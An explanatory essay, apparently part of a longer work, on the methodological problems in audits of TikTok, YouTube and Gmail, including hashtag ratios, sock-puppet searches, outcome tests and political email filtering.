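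### What a hashtag total counts

A hashtag's total is the number of posts that users have tagged with it, so of the four factors that make up an output count, the institute had mostly measured supply. If TikTok's feed had never shown anyone a video about Tibet, the total for #tibet would have stayed the same as long as people kept posting. Suppression could lower the total only if TikTok deleted videos or blocked the hashtag, or if creators noticed that nobody was watching and stopped posting.

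J. Nathan Matias, who studies platform algorithms, made this objection in a comment on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog post, *TikTok Editorial Analysis* (Schneier, 2024). Schneier had called the report a serious analysis with a method that looked sound. Matias wrote that nobody can infer a biased algorithm from the number of posts per hashtag, because the platforms have different users and creators, and people may post more about a subject on one of them. Schneier later added a note that readers had complaints about the methodology.

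Post totals are also a poor guide to what people see. TikTok wrote in its letter that in the United States #standwithIsrael had fewer videos than #freePalestine but 68 per cent more views per video. TikTok supplied these figures and chose the two hashtags, but the general point is sound, since a thousand videos with ten views each get fewer views in total than one video with a million.

A total can still reveal an intervention if the platform deletes posts. The institute's draft included Covid-related hashtags, which were much rarer on TikTok than on Instagram. TikTok replied that it had blocked the "China Virus" hashtag as hate speech that was fuelling violence, and the institute removed the example before publication. The low count reflected a deliberate act, but it would have been the same whether TikTok had acted to protect Asian Americans or to please Beijing, which would presumably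 have welcomed the block too.

### Instagram's head start

The best-known criticism came from Paul Matzko, writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Instagram launched in 2010 and TikTok reached the international market in 2017, yet the study had compared every post ever made on each. A subject people discussed heavily in the early 2010s but less since would be rarer on TikTok even if TikTok had never interfered with a post.

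An invented example shows how large this effect can be. From 2017 to 2023, Instagram gets two posts a year for each unit of public interest in a subject and TikTok gets one, in line with their sizes. From 2011 to 2016, Instagram is on its own and still growing, so it gets half a post a year for each unit. Interest in the subject is 10 units in each of the six early years and 1 unit in each of the seven later ones.

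Instagram: (0.5 × 10 × 6) + (2 × 1 × 7) = 30 + 14 = 44 posts

TikTok: 1 × 1 × 7 = 7 posts

Without any suppression, the ratio is 44:7, or about 6.3:1. If interest had begun only in 2017, it would have been 14:7, exactly the 2:1 that the auditor expected. If interest had stayed level at 1 throughout, it would have been 17:7, or about 2.4:1. So the head start matters a great deal for subjects that have faded and hardly at all for the rest.

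The same arithmetic can be run backwards to find how far interest would have to have fallen to produce each of the institute's ratios. For the Uyghur hashtags' ratio of 11.1, interest would have to have been about 21 times as high in the six early years as in the seven later ones. For Tibet's 37.7, it would have to have been 83 times as high. Matzko cited US Google searches for "Tibet", which had declined for years, with spikes of up to 15 times the usual level in April 2008 and December 2016. Short spikes of that size are far smaller than an 83-fold difference sustained over six years. Matzko also wrote that Instagram already had hundreds of millions of users during both spikes, but it did not exist in April 2008, so only the second spike supports his argument.

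Instagram's head start explains even less of the gap for Ukraine. Reason suggested that some of it might go back to 2014, when Russia annexed Crimea and TikTok did not yet exist. But #StandWithUkraine had 12 Instagram posts for every TikTok post, and most of its use must stem from the full-scale invasion of February 2022, when TikTok was already enormous.

The example overstates TikTok's early size, because it assumes that the app was fully grown in 2017. Large protests took place in Hong Kong in 2019, while TikTok was still catching up with Instagram. If TikTok got only 0.2 posts per unit of interest that year against Instagram's two, a subject confined to 2019 would show a ratio of 10:1. That is far below 206:1, so Hong Kong is one of the harder cases for the critics. TikTok also withdrew from Hong Kong in July 2020, so the people most likely to post about the protests could no longer do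 so on the app, though the largest demonstrations were over by then.

Matzko's criticism of the method is correct and can explain part of the disparity. If a fair expected ratio for Tibet were 6:1 rather than 2:1, the unexplained part of the observed ratio would shrink from a factor of 19 to a factor of six.

### Who uses each app, and where

Matzko's other criticism was that the two apps have users of different ages. In the United States, he wrote, the largest age group on TikTok was 10 to 19, with 25 per cent of users, while the largest on Instagram was 25 to 34, with 27.4 per cent. People who were students during the Tibetan unrest of 2008 are more likely to post about Tibet than people who were toddlers at the time.

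The age gap may be smaller than these figures imply. In written answers to US senators in March 2024, TikTok (2024) said it believed its average American user was over 30. But the company had an interest in appearing less like an app for children, and the average can exceed 30 even if a quarter of users are teenagers.

This kind of age gap cannot produce a large ratio, whatever the exact ages. Even if only people over 25 posted about Tibet, and they made up 70 per cent of Instagram's users and 50 per cent of TikTok's, Instagram would have only 1.4 times as many posts about Tibet per user. If younger people posted about it too, the ratio would be smaller. A difference in users produces a large ratio only when the people who care about a subject are nearly absent from one platform, which is much more likely when the users differ by country than by age.

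The hashtag totals are worldwide, but India has been nearly absent from TikTok since the Indian government blocked it and other Chinese apps in June 2020. *What we can learn from TikTok through its Research API* (2024) sampled videos through the interface that TikTok offers to academics, and found that over 40 per cent of those from early 2019 came from India. The ban made that share fall steeply. Instagram stayed open in India, so its totals include everything Indians have posted since. This matters for Tibet, because the Dalai Lama and a large community of Tibetan exiles lived in India throughout the period. It also matters for Israel. Semafor's *TikTok tells advertisers Israel is trending but not Palestine* noted that TikTok's worldwide content may lean towards the Palestinians because the app is popular in Muslim-majority countries and blocked in India, which is largely pro-Israel.

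The ratio between two hashtags on TikTok in the same period can differ by a factor of more than four, depending on which countries an auditor includes. Axios' *On TikTok, views of pro-Palestine posts far surpass views of pro-Israel posts* (2023) reported TikTok's post counts for two weeks of October 2023. Users worldwide posted 210,000 times with #StandwithPalestine and 17,000 times with #StandwithIsrael, a ratio of about 12:1. In the United States, the counts were 8,000 and 3,000, a ratio of less than 3:1.

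People who campaign against the Chinese government may also avoid TikTok because it is Chinese-owned, and figures on users' age and country would not capture this. If many Uyghur, Tibetan and Hong Kong activists do avoid it, all of their hashtags will be scarce there even without any suppression. Nobody in the dispute measured how many do.

### The 225 million Kashmir posts

The institute gave special weight to #StandWithKashmir. It recorded over 225 million TikTok posts with the hashtag, about ten times the total for all the other political hashtags in its sample. The institute found it hard to imagine activity on this scale without the platform's knowledge and consent.

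The 225 million figure is also very unlikely to be a count of posts. #StandwithPalestine gathered 210,000 posts in the two weeks that Axios covered, near the start of a war that dominated the world's news. At that rate, 225 million posts would take about 41 years. But 225 million views would be unremarkable for a hashtag popular in Pakistan. Two hashtags from a Ramadan campaign there reached 675 million and 1 billion views, according to Arab News' *TikTok says Pakistan Ramadan campaign got 2.5 billion views*, and the news agency ANI reported 933 million for a slogan of the Pakistan Tehreek-i-Insaf party.

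TikTok published both post and view counts at the time. Until January 2024 its hashtag pages showed total views, as Harwell (2024) explained in the Washington Post article *TikTok removes feature that critics used to study Israel-Gaza war videos*, and researchers had also used the advertisers' tool to compare viewership. The institute presented its figure as posts, and Reason repeated it as such, so a mix-up with views is only an inference from its size. Reason gives the totals for the three Kashmir hashtags as 229,231,866 on TikTok and 370,407 on Instagram. If the TikTok total counts views, the anomaly could disappear, because an average of 619 views per video would give the two platforms the same number of posts.

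If the number does count posts, an organised campaign is a more plausible explanation than India's block on TikTok. The block removed Indian users, few of whom would have written #StandWithKashmir, and it did not stop Pakistanis from using the hashtag on Instagram. Dawn's *#RedForKashmir* shows that the hashtag was already circulating in August 2019, when India revoked the autonomy of Jammu and Kashmir. That month, accounts based in Pakistan pushed similar hashtags on Twitter, according to DFRLab's *the Pakistani side of politically charged hashtags amid Kashmir's digital blackout* (2020). *IIOJK*, by the Indian research group DFRAC, goes further and describes #StandWithKashmir as central to campaigns coordinated by Pakistani government agencies, though an Indian source on this subject calls for some caution.

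Reason suggested that somebody may have used bots to flood TikTok with the hashtag. Ordinary users may also have added it to unrelated videos, since the study of TikTok's research interface found that people attach some hashtags because they believe these bring more viewers. In either case, the posts would have come from outside the company.

### Whether the comparison topics match

The institute responded to the objection that the ratios merely reflected differences between the platforms. It argued that if Instagram's age or users explained the ratios, they should also have distorted those for popular culture and American politics, which were close to 2:1. Nearly all the sensitive topics were scarce on TikTok, and the institute believed that China would want the one exception to be abundant. The researchers told NBC News that this pattern was too clear to ignore and that organic factors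 could not easily explain it.

TikTok's past conduct also gives the suspicion some support. The Guardian reported in 2019 that the company had instructed moderators to censor videos mentioning Tiananmen Square and other subjects sensitive to Beijing. TikTok also blocked, and later reinstated, an American teenager who had drawn attention to the repression of the Uyghurs. Because the hashtag totals go back to 2017, deletions from that period would still have lowered them in December 2023. Some of the shortfall in Hong Kong and Tiananmen hashtags could therefore be the result of censorship in 2019. However, the institute's conclusion was about how TikTok treats content now, and a cumulative total can't show when any censorship happened.

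The strength of the reply depends on whether the comparison topics resemble the sensitive ones in everything except their importance to China. Dividing the Tibet ratio by the popular-culture ratio gives 37.7/2.2, or about 17. This removes the effect of anything that applies equally to all hashtags on a platform, such as the number of users, but not of anything that affects Tibet and Taylor Swift hashtags differently.

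The hashtags being compared differ in age and audience. The comparison list includes #barbiemovie, #gta6, #trump2024 and #votebiden, which people had reason to use mainly after both apps existed, while Tibet and Tiananmen Square are older causes. American politics and global pop stars also have large followings in places where both apps operate, but much of the interest in Tibet, Taiwan and Hong Kong comes from places where TikTok is absent or less used. Format also matters, as Matzko pointed out, because Instagram began with photographs and TikTok with short videos. The hashtags in the Taiwan group, #taiwan (with and without a flag), #amazingtaiwan and #taiwanlife, look more like captions for travel pictures than political slogans.

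The comparison topics varied more than their averages suggest. Reason compared individual hashtags and found 19.4 Instagram posts for each TikTok post tagged #Potus, 6.8 for #ProLife, 3.8 for #HarryStyles and 0.6 for #Trump2024. The highest ratio is 32 times the lowest. Relative to Instagram, #Potus was scarcer on TikTok than the Uyghur and Taiwan groups, yet nobody has accused China of suppressing it. The gap between #Potus and #Trump2024 is consistent with Instagram's head start, since #Potus has been in use for much longer, but two hashtags are weak evidence.

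With a spread this wide, the smaller anomalies are hard to tell apart from ordinary variation. The Uyghur hashtags were about five times as scarce on TikTok as popular culture would predict, and three innocent factors of about 1.7 each, multiplied together, would be enough to produce that. Explaining the factor of 17 for Tibet would take three factors of about 2.6, which is less likely but possible if Instagram's head start, India's absence from TikTok and a taste for landscape photography all widened the gap. The Hong Kong ratios would be much harder to explain this way. The institute appears to have found some gaps too large for any single innocent explanation proposed, but to have had no data for testing several of them together.

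The agreement among the topics is also weaker evidence than it looks. Hashtags about Tibet, Tiananmen Square, Hong Kong and the Uyghurs probably come from the same activists, who are reluctant to use Chinese-owned software. If one hidden factor makes all these hashtags scarce, their agreement counts as little more than one observation. Kashmir would have been valuable evidence because its hashtags are not scarce, as the theory predicts, but that result rests on the 225 million figure. The pro-Palestinian hashtags, at 1.3:1, match the ratio of the two user bases, although other research by the institute treats pro-Palestinian content as favourable to China's interests.

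A more convincing comparison would use foreign political causes that have a similar history and spread of supporters but matter little to Beijing, such as Catalan independence or the war in Yemen. If Instagram had ten posts on those subjects for each one on TikTok, the ratios for sensitive topics would no longer look strange. A ratio of two to one would make the institute's case much stronger.

### In the Senate and the House of Commons

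Politicians cited the report before a better comparison was available. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, said it showed TikTok to be a tool to "brazenly spread disinformation", as quoted in The New York Times' *Topics Suppressed in China Are Underrepresented on TikTok, Study Says*. On 31 January 2024, Senator Ted Cruz questioned Shou Chew, TikTok's chief executive, about the numbers at a Judiciary Committee hearing (transcript in Rev, 2024). Cruz read out ratios of 8:1 for #Uyghur, 30:1 for #Tibet, 57:1 for #TiananmenSquare and 174:1 for #HongKongProtest, compared them with 2:1 for Taylor Swift and Donald Trump, and asked what censorship TikTok was carrying out for the Chinese government.

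Chew said "None", and that the Cato Institute had debunked the analysis. He made the relevant point that TikTok had not been around as long as other apps, but he also accused the institute behind the analysis of "selectively choosing some words over some periods". The institute's mistake was that it had not chosen a period at all. Cruz asked several times why the gap was so much bigger for Hong Kong than for Taylor Swift, and Chew never explained it.

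The claim grew stronger in Canada, where Joel Finkelstein, the institute's founder, told a House of Commons committee in spring 2024 that the discrepancies "argued for a mass suppression of information", according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #115 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*. The written report had described a strong possibility and said that more research was needed. When the same committee questioned TikTok in October, the Liberal member Anthony Housefather read out the report's conclusion. Steve de Eyre of TikTok Canada replied that the institute had created fake accounts that behaved as no human would. His description applies to a later study of search results, not to the hashtag counts. Housefather then pointed out that TikTok had used the hashtag method in its own defence, according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #135 for Access to Information,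 Privacy and Ethics*.

Housefather was right that it is inconsistent to reject Instagram's post counts per hashtag as evidence that TikTok is biased but accept them as evidence that it is fair. Instagram's 27:1 ratio of #FreePalestine to #standwithIsrael shows that a large gap can arise on a platform with no Chinese owner, but not whether TikTok's gap would have been the same without intervention.

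The critics TikTok quoted were more careful than the company. Chew called the study "debunked", but Matzko had described it as poorly designed and wrote that nothing in his article proved that TikTok "did not or could not manipulate its algorithm". Reason allowed that the scarcity of certain hashtags could still be deliberate, and Matias called possible manipulation an important question to investigate.

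Matzko suggested repeating the count for a fixed period in which both platforms existed, and the Network Contagion Research Institute later called its study preliminary. But within weeks of publication, TikTok removed the search for specific hashtags from its tool for advertisers, according to AP's *TikTok restricts tool used by researchers*. The company said people had misused the tool to draw inaccurate conclusions. Political hashtags that some researchers had saved in the tool also disappeared, including #UyghurGenocide and #TiananmenSquare. The institute said in 2024 that the change had made its December findings impossible to replicate. The change also made it much harder to check whether the Kashmir figure counted posts or views.

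Academics whom TikTok approves for its research interface can still count posts within a fixed period. Elizabeth Radway and Laura Edelson did this for the Gaza war in *Updating our Israel/Gaza analysis 2 Years On*, collecting videos with pro-Israel and pro-Palestinian hashtags from 2 to 10 September 2025. They changed some hashtags whose meanings had drifted since the first round. A fixed window removes the head start, but a count of posts still measures how much users posted.

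## Separating the system's choices from the users' choices

Users choose what to watch as well as what to post, and most ranking systems use their viewing choices to decide what to show next. If the users of one video app enjoy clips opposing the airport and the users of another skip them, two identical ranking systems will soon show different feeds. An auditor who compares the feeds will find a difference and may blame one of the companies for it.

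The users are a confounder in this comparison. *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (Merkov, Rohde and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which people who drink more champagne live longer, but among people with the same income, those who drink more die earlier. Richer people buy more champagne and also live longer, so comparing drinkers with non-drinkers largely means comparing rich people with poor people. Comparing TikTok with Instagram can likewise become a comparison of their users.

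### What a new account inherits

Auditors often open a new sock-puppet account so that no earlier viewing affects the results, which is a worthwhile precaution. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, ran TikTok accounts that watched every video on one topic, such as cooking or sports betting, alongside accounts that skipped everything. The feed responded to what the accounts watched and to what they marked "Not Interested". Results from an account with a history therefore depend on that history as well as on the app.

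A new account has no history, so the app chooses what to show it mostly from other people's behaviour. Suppose two apps both show newcomers the ten airport videos that the largest share of viewers watched to the end. On an app with young users, eight of the ten support the airport. On an app with older users, three do. An auditor who opens a blank account on each will find this difference even though neither company has promoted or suppressed either side. Giving both accounts the same age may not help, because 16-year-olds on one app can differ from those on the other.

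Newcomers to the first app do see mostly supporters' videos, and a critic could reasonably object to a rule that lets the majority's taste decide what they see. But that objection applies to every subject on the app, so it isn't evidence that the company treats the airport's opponents worse than anyone else.

### Four searches on three platforms

Finkelstein, Yanovsky and colleagues studied what TikTok, Instagram and YouTube return to new accounts in *Information manipulation on TikTok and its relation to American users' beliefs* (*Frontiers in Social Psychology*, 2025). Several of the researchers belong to the institute behind the 2023 hashtag report. In July 2024 they used 24 new accounts on each platform, all posing as 16-year-olds in the United States. Each account searched for one term (Uyghur, Xinjiang, Tibet or Tiananmen), and the team aimed to collect the first 300 videos for each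 term on each platform. TikTok stopped returning videos after 158 for Tiananmen and 282 for Tibet, and the three platforms together returned 3,435 videos.

Two analysts classified every video as favourable to the Chinese Communist Party, critical of it, neutral or irrelevant, and a third settled disagreements. The table gives the percentage of results that were critical.

| Search term | TikTok | Instagram | YouTube |
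|---|---|---|---|
| Tiananmen | 19.6 | 56.7 | 64.7 |
| Tibet | 5.0 | 31.7 | 12.0 |
| Uyghur | 10.7 | 84.0 | 19.0 |
| Xinjiang | 2.3 | 17.3 | 21.7 |

TikTok had the smallest share for every term, but favourable videos did not make up the difference. For Xinjiang, they were 24 per cent of TikTok's results, against 49 per cent on Instagram and 53 per cent on YouTube. Instead, irrelevant videos made up between 31 and 69 per cent of TikTok's results, depending on the term. They never exceeded 8 per cent on Instagram, and on YouTube they were 2 or 3 per cent for every term except Tibet, where they were 33 per cent.

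Finkelstein and colleagues had predicted the irrelevant videos, because earlier research found that the Chinese government fabricates social media posts to distract people from sensitive subjects. But a search engine with few matching videos will fill its results with loosely related ones, so a shortage of uploads could also explain them. Leaving out the irrelevant videos changes the comparison somewhat. Critical videos then make up 36 per cent of TikTok's results for Tiananmen, against 61 per cent on Instagram and 67 per cent on YouTube. For Uyghur, TikTok's share rises to 27 per cent, above YouTube's 20 per cent. For Tibet and Xinjiang, TikTok's share remains far below that of both other platforms.

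The researchers counted news coverage as neutral, reasoning that reporters recount events rather than condemn them. A news item about the anniversary of the Tiananmen massacre therefore did not count as critical, even though China censors the subject. This rule did not create the gap, because if every neutral Tiananmen video had counted as critical, the shares would still have been 28 per cent on TikTok, 76 per cent on Instagram and 89 per cent on YouTube. The definition of "favourable" is more doubtful. It included scenic pictures of the square that left out the massacre, and videos of Uyghur food, dance and dress, which people post for many reasons unrelated to the party.

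### Likes as evidence of what users want

Finkelstein and colleagues raised the objection that TikTok may simply attract people who prefer content that Beijing would like to promote. To test this, they collected the number of likes and comments on each video, reasoning that if users' tastes explained the results, the favourable videos should also be the popular ones.

They found the opposite. Across the four searches, TikTok returned 250 favourable videos and 84 critical ones, or about three to one. Yet the average critical video had 113,767 likes, about four times the average favourable video's 28,152. The ratio for comments was nearly the same. The researchers concluded that TikTok suppresses content critical of the party.

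The finding does count against the simplest version of the objection, that TikTok's users dislike criticism of China. But the researchers based their account of TikTok's ranking, which rewards likes, comments and viewing time, on reports about the For You feed, while the data they collected were search results. A search engine presumably gives more weight to how well a video matches the query.

Likes also depend on how many people have seen a video, which the platform partly decides. A video with 113,767 likes has reached at least that many accounts, which would be unusual for content the company wants to hide, though a filter could let a few hits through. Park (2026), in *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, examined six months of logs from a news app and warned against treating engagement as a record of taste alone, because clicks also depend on an article's position and on what else is on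 offer. Likes per view would have been a better measure, but Instagram did not provide view counts, so Finkelstein and colleagues used only the figures available from all three platforms.

### The outcome test and its flaw

Comparing the likes of the videos in the results is a form of outcome test, which looks for bias by comparing how well the selected items from each group perform. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) credits the idea to the economist Becker, who used it to study discrimination. If a bank's minority borrowers repay more often than its white borrowers, the bank may be setting a higher bar for minority applicants by lending only to exceptionally safe ones. By the same reasoning, if critical videos get more likes than favourable ones, TikTok must be setting a higher bar for critical videos.

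The outcome test is flawed because it averages everything that cleared the bar, when only the items that barely cleared it show where the bar is. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* describes a bank that lends to everyone with at least a 50 per cent chance of repaying. One group of its borrowers repays 71 per cent of the time and the other 64 per cent, because the first group contains more very safe applicants. Someone using the test would wrongly conclude that the bank had been stricter with the first group. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, examined 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and concluded that the flaw can produce misleading results in practice as well as in theory.

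Suppose an app shows every video that has at least 10,000 likes, whatever its politics. Tourist boards and travellers upload many pleasant videos of China, and most attract modest interest. Fewer people upload criticism, but a larger proportion of those videos reach 10,000 likes, so the app shows a larger proportion of them.

| | Favourable videos | Critical videos |
|---|---|---|
| With 2,000 likes (not shown) | 700 | 100 |
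| With 10,000 likes (shown) | 270 | 40 |
| With 160,000 likes (shown) | 30 | 60 |
| Total shown | 300 | 100 |
| Average likes of those shown | 25,000 | 100,000 |

The app applies the same threshold to every video, yet it shows three favourable videos for each critical one, and the critical videos have four times as many likes. Finkelstein and colleagues found almost exactly the same pattern on TikTok.

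The test can also miss bias. A second app might show favourable videos only if they have at least 10,000 likes, and critical ones only if they have at least 20,000. Its favourable videos are the same as in the table, and it has 200 critical videos with 10,000 likes each and 50 with 25,000. It shows only the 50, and their average of 25,000 likes matches the average for the favourable videos it shows. The outcome test detects no bias, although the app has hidden 200 critical videos that were as popular as 270 of the favourable videos it showed.

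*Choosing an algorithmic fairness metric for an online marketplace* (2022), a paper about LinkedIn, explains why outsiders find this problem hard to fix. A group's average outcome depends on both the standard applied to it and how quality varies within it, and auditors usually cannot see how quality varies. *An Outcome Test of Discrimination for Ranked Lists* (2021) develops one remedy, which is to compare items next to each other in a ranking. Using this method, an auditor would check whether critical videos regularly outperform the favourable ones placed just above them. Neighbouring items in a long list tend to be of similar quality, which reduces the problem, but the test can still miss a small bias. Simoiu and colleagues instead use a statistical model to estimate the standard and the spread of quality together.

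### The same comparison on Instagram and YouTube

If a mismatch between likes and results proves suppression on one platform, it should prove suppression on any platform. The table applies this reasoning to all three platforms, using the totals in Finkelstein and colleagues' paper. The last row is the first row divided by the second, so a value of 1 would mean that the mix of results matched the mix of likes.

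| | TikTok | Instagram | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable videos shown for each critical one | 2.98 | 0.50 | 1.05 |
| Likes on the average favourable video for each like on the average critical one | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.42 |
| Mismatch in favour of the party | 12.0 | 3.9 | 2.5 |

On Instagram, critical videos got 7.7 times as many likes as favourable ones but were only twice as common. On YouTube they got 2.4 times as many likes and were slightly less common. The researchers' reasoning about TikTok would imply that these two American companies are also suppressing criticism of the Chinese government. The conclusion would be the same using comments instead of likes, where the mismatches for the three platforms are 11.6, 2.5 and 3.1.

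Finkelstein and colleagues noticed this and wrote that even the American platforms might have a modest bias in China's favour, which deserved further investigation. Chinese propaganda accounts on those platforms could contribute to it. But elsewhere in the paper they describe the results on Instagram and YouTube as approximately proportionate to engagement, despite a fourfold mismatch. A simpler explanation is that a larger proportion of critical videos become big hits on all three platforms, in which case the comparison can suggest suppression even where there is none.

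TikTok's mismatch is still three to five times as large as the others. This could be because of suppression, because likes on TikTok are more concentrated on a few huge hits, or because the critical videos with the most likes come mostly from one of the four searches, which the averages combine. The researchers have posted their data online, so others could compare the least popular videos that appeared on each side.

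In a third study in the same paper, the researchers surveyed 1,214 American adults and found that people who spent more time on TikTok rated China's human rights record more favourably, even after adjusting for age, party and use of other platforms. They presented this as consistent with TikTok's content influencing its users, but conceded that people with favourable views of China may choose to spend more time on TikTok. If so, the platform has the kind of audience that the user-preference explanation requires.

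### Six search terms in Poland

Krzyśpiak, Kowieski and Mazek (2026), in *Algorithm Manipulation*, adapted the method to Poland. They created six TikTok accounts for users aged up to 25 and searched for six phrases in Polish twice a week from July to October 2025, using three accounts per phrase. They recorded the first 20 results of each search and collected 9,593 entries. Many of these must be repeats of the same videos, so the total overstates the amount of evidence.

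| Search phrase (translated) | Pro-China | Neutral | Critical | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xinjiang | 59% | 37% | 1% | 3% |
| Tibet | 45% | 40% | 1% | 14% |
| Tiananmen Square massacre | 6% | 10% | 77% | 7% |
| Taiwan | 0% | 93% | 5% | 2% |
| Human rights in China | 35% | 1% | 34% | 30% |
| Re-education camps in China | 1% | 0% | 10% | 89% |

A Polish teenager who searched TikTok for Xinjiang in those months would have learned almost nothing about the detention of Uyghurs. That matters whatever the cause, but the cause is harder to establish. The researchers recorded no likes or views and did not run the searches on another platform. They acknowledged that they could not tell whether the pattern came from the algorithm or from the large number of propaganda channels on TikTok. They also noted that people in Poland do not discuss China daily, so there may be few critical videos in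 Polish.

The researchers interpret even the exceptions as possible signs of manipulation. They suggest that the scarcity of criticism in the Xinjiang results may point to a biased algorithm. But when 77 per cent of the Tiananmen results turned out to be critical, they suggested that TikTok might be deliberately allowing criticism on that subject to look impartial. They also suggested that TikTok might have deliberately avoided pro-Chinese propaganda about Taiwan to prevent accusations of censorship. If both the presence and the absence of criticism point to manipulation, no search result could have counted against the theory.

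### YouTube and radicalisation

In the late 2010s, critics said YouTube's recommendations were leading viewers towards political extremism. Some researchers tested the claim with programs that started from a chosen video and followed the recommended links, often without logging in. Such a crawl shows where the links lead, but not how many people follow them or what those people would have watched otherwise.

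Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, describe how later studies reached different conclusions depending on their method. Audits in which bots or volunteers followed a fixed rule, such as always choosing a recommended video, found that the recommendations became ideologically slanted. Studies of real people's browsing records found that, on average, viewers did not watch more radical videos over time or as a session went on, and that those who watched such videos also tended to consume similar material on other sites. The audits had no real viewer to compare YouTube's recommendations with, and the browsing records showed viewers' choices without the recommendations they had been offered.

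In an invented example, a bot with a far-right viewing history follows YouTube's recommendations for 60 videos, and 20 of them are far-right. A bot with a centrist history does the same and gets one. An auditor with only these figures would report that YouTube recommends extremist videos to people who have shown an interest in them. But if the real person whose history the first bot copied went on to watch 35 far-right videos out of 60, following the recommendations would have led that person to watch fewer of them.

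Hosseinmardi and colleagues made this comparison using the viewing histories of 125 people from a panel of American desktop users, 93 of them from the small group with heavily far-right news diets. For each person, four logged-in bots watched the same 60 videos from that person's history, so that YouTube had the same information about each bot. One bot then watched the next 60 videos in the history. The other three followed rules instead. One always took the top video in the sidebar, one picked at random from the sidebar, and one picked at random from the homepage.

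The rule-following bots ended up with less partisan videos than the real viewers did. The difference was small for centrist viewers and grew with the amount of far-right content a person watched. In another experiment, bots watched far-right videos and then switched to a moderate viewer's history. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 moderate videos, but a small share remained on the homepage even after 90.

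This is better evidence than a count of recommendations, but it does not settle the original accusation. YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019 and said this cut viewing of borderline content and harmful misinformation by 50 to 70 per cent. The experiments took place in 2023, so the critics may have been right about the earlier system, which nobody outside the company can now rebuild. The viewers whose histories the bots replayed had also been seeing YouTube's recommendations for some time. If the homepage had helped to turn a person into a heavy viewer of far-right videos, this design would count that as the person's own preference.

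Kaplan and colleagues later applied the idea of identical histories to TikTok's mobile app. They copied accounts by replaying the network traffic that the app had sent to TikTok, and checked that TikTok treated the copies alike. They then had some copies skip videos on the topic they had been watching and others mark them "Not Interested". Both actions reduced the topic's share of the feed, and "Not Interested" usually worked better. When some of the accounts resumed watching the topic, it came to dominate many of their feeds again, more often for cooking and fitness than for sports betting. Other users' past behavior affects every copy equally, so it cannot explain a difference between copies, but it could explain a difference between TikTok and Instagram.

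### Political email in the spam folder

The dispute over Gmail's spam filter began with an unusually careful output count, *A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms* (Iqbal, Khan and colleagues, 2022). The researchers created 102 email accounts on Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo and subscribed them to the mailing lists of 236 candidates in the 2020 US elections. Over five months the accounts received more than 318,000 campaign emails. The researchers left 22 accounts on each service untouched and acted on the mail in the others in various ways.

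| Accounts | Left-wing campaigns' emails marked as spam | Right-wing campaigns' emails marked as spam |
|---|---|---|
| Gmail, untouched | 8.2% | 67.6% |
| Gmail, after moving everything in the inbox to spam | 54.2% | 83.9% |
| Gmail, after moving everything in spam to the inbox | 0% | 5.3% |
| Outlook, untouched | 95.8% | 75.4% |

Critics of Google widely quoted the first row as proof of political bias, usually without the third row. There, the gap falls from 59 percentage points to about five after the account holder has repeatedly moved campaign emails out of the spam folder. Reading the emails without moving them made almost no difference. Only four Gmail accounts received each treatment, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the change is too large to be a quirk of one account.

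Outlook and Yahoo leaned the other way, with Yahoo marking 14 percentage points more of the left's emails as spam. All three services received mail from the same campaigns, so the campaigns' mailing habits alone cannot explain why only Gmail marked a larger share of Republican emails as spam. To account for differences in the kinds of email the two parties wrote, Iqbal and colleagues matched emails from each side on features such as length, number of links and use of capital letters, and separately on subject matter. The gap on Gmail shrank by up to 17 points but stayed above 40 in every case.

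Matching emails on their text doesn't account for how other people had treated them. A spam filter learns from millions of users, and the untouched accounts had no history of their own to outweigh what it had learned. If more Gmail users had reported Republican fundraising emails as spam, those reports would have affected filtering in the untouched accounts too. Iqbal and colleagues mention this possibility and write that they had no reason to believe the services had created the biases deliberately. They also did not match on the sender's server, because they thought it unlikely to matter, although the two parties relied on partly different marketing firms. Gmail marked a larger share of either side's mail as spam in weeks when that side sent more of it, so sending more email could also have raised a campaign's spam rate.

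The effect was still harmful. Few people open their spam folders, so a typical user who never corrected the filter would have missed most of the Republican emails they had signed up for. Google also chose to let one person's complaints influence another's inbox. The researchers had good grounds to ask email companies to audit their filters, but the figures were poor evidence that Google meant to help the Democrats.

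Republican committees nevertheless used the study to make that accusation, telling the Federal Election Commission that the filter amounted to an illegal corporate contribution to Democratic campaigns. The FEC's *First General Counsel's Report*, dated 30 November 2022, recommended dismissing the complaint because Google had credibly asserted that it applied the filter neutrally and for commercial reasons. The commissioners agreed 6–0, according to the FEC's *MUR #7991*. They accepted that the study appeared to show a disparate impact but pointed to the researchers' caution about motive, the Daily Caller News Foundation reported.

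The Republican National Committee also sued Google in October 2022, alleging that Gmail had diverted its emails to spam for a short period each month from February to September of that year. Its complaint cited the study's figures of 68 and 8 per cent, according to MediaPost's *Court Won't Revive RNC Suit Against Google Over Spam Filters*, although they came from the 2020 election. Google's spokesman told Fortune (2022) that its filters "reflect users' actions". Goldman wrote in *Ninth Circuit Deletes RNC's Lawsuit Over Gmail's Spam Filter* (2026) that the committee had deliberately misread the study and that the researchers had objected. In *Republican National Committee v. Google Inc* (2026), the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of the case on legal grounds, including that the committee was not a Gmail user, without deciding whether the filter was biased.

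A filter can also make errors that have nothing to do with its users' choices or anyone's politics. Barrabi (2026) reported in the New York Post article *Email spam filters cost GOP fundraisers estimated $117M in donations last year* that Google relied until September 2025 on a popular spam blacklist that wrongly flagged emails from WinRed, the Republican donation platform. Two economists estimated the $117 million loss by comparing first-time donations during two periods in 2025 with their normal level, and they found losses among users of Outlook and Yahoo as well as Gmail.

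In September 2026 Google began letting verified political committees bypass Gmail's usual spam filtering. Horne (2026) reports in *Gmail is making it harder to ignore political fundraising emails* that the committees must meet security requirements and keep their spam rate below 0.3 per cent. That rate depends on how often recipients report the emails as spam, so a party that annoys more of its subscribers can still lose the exemption.

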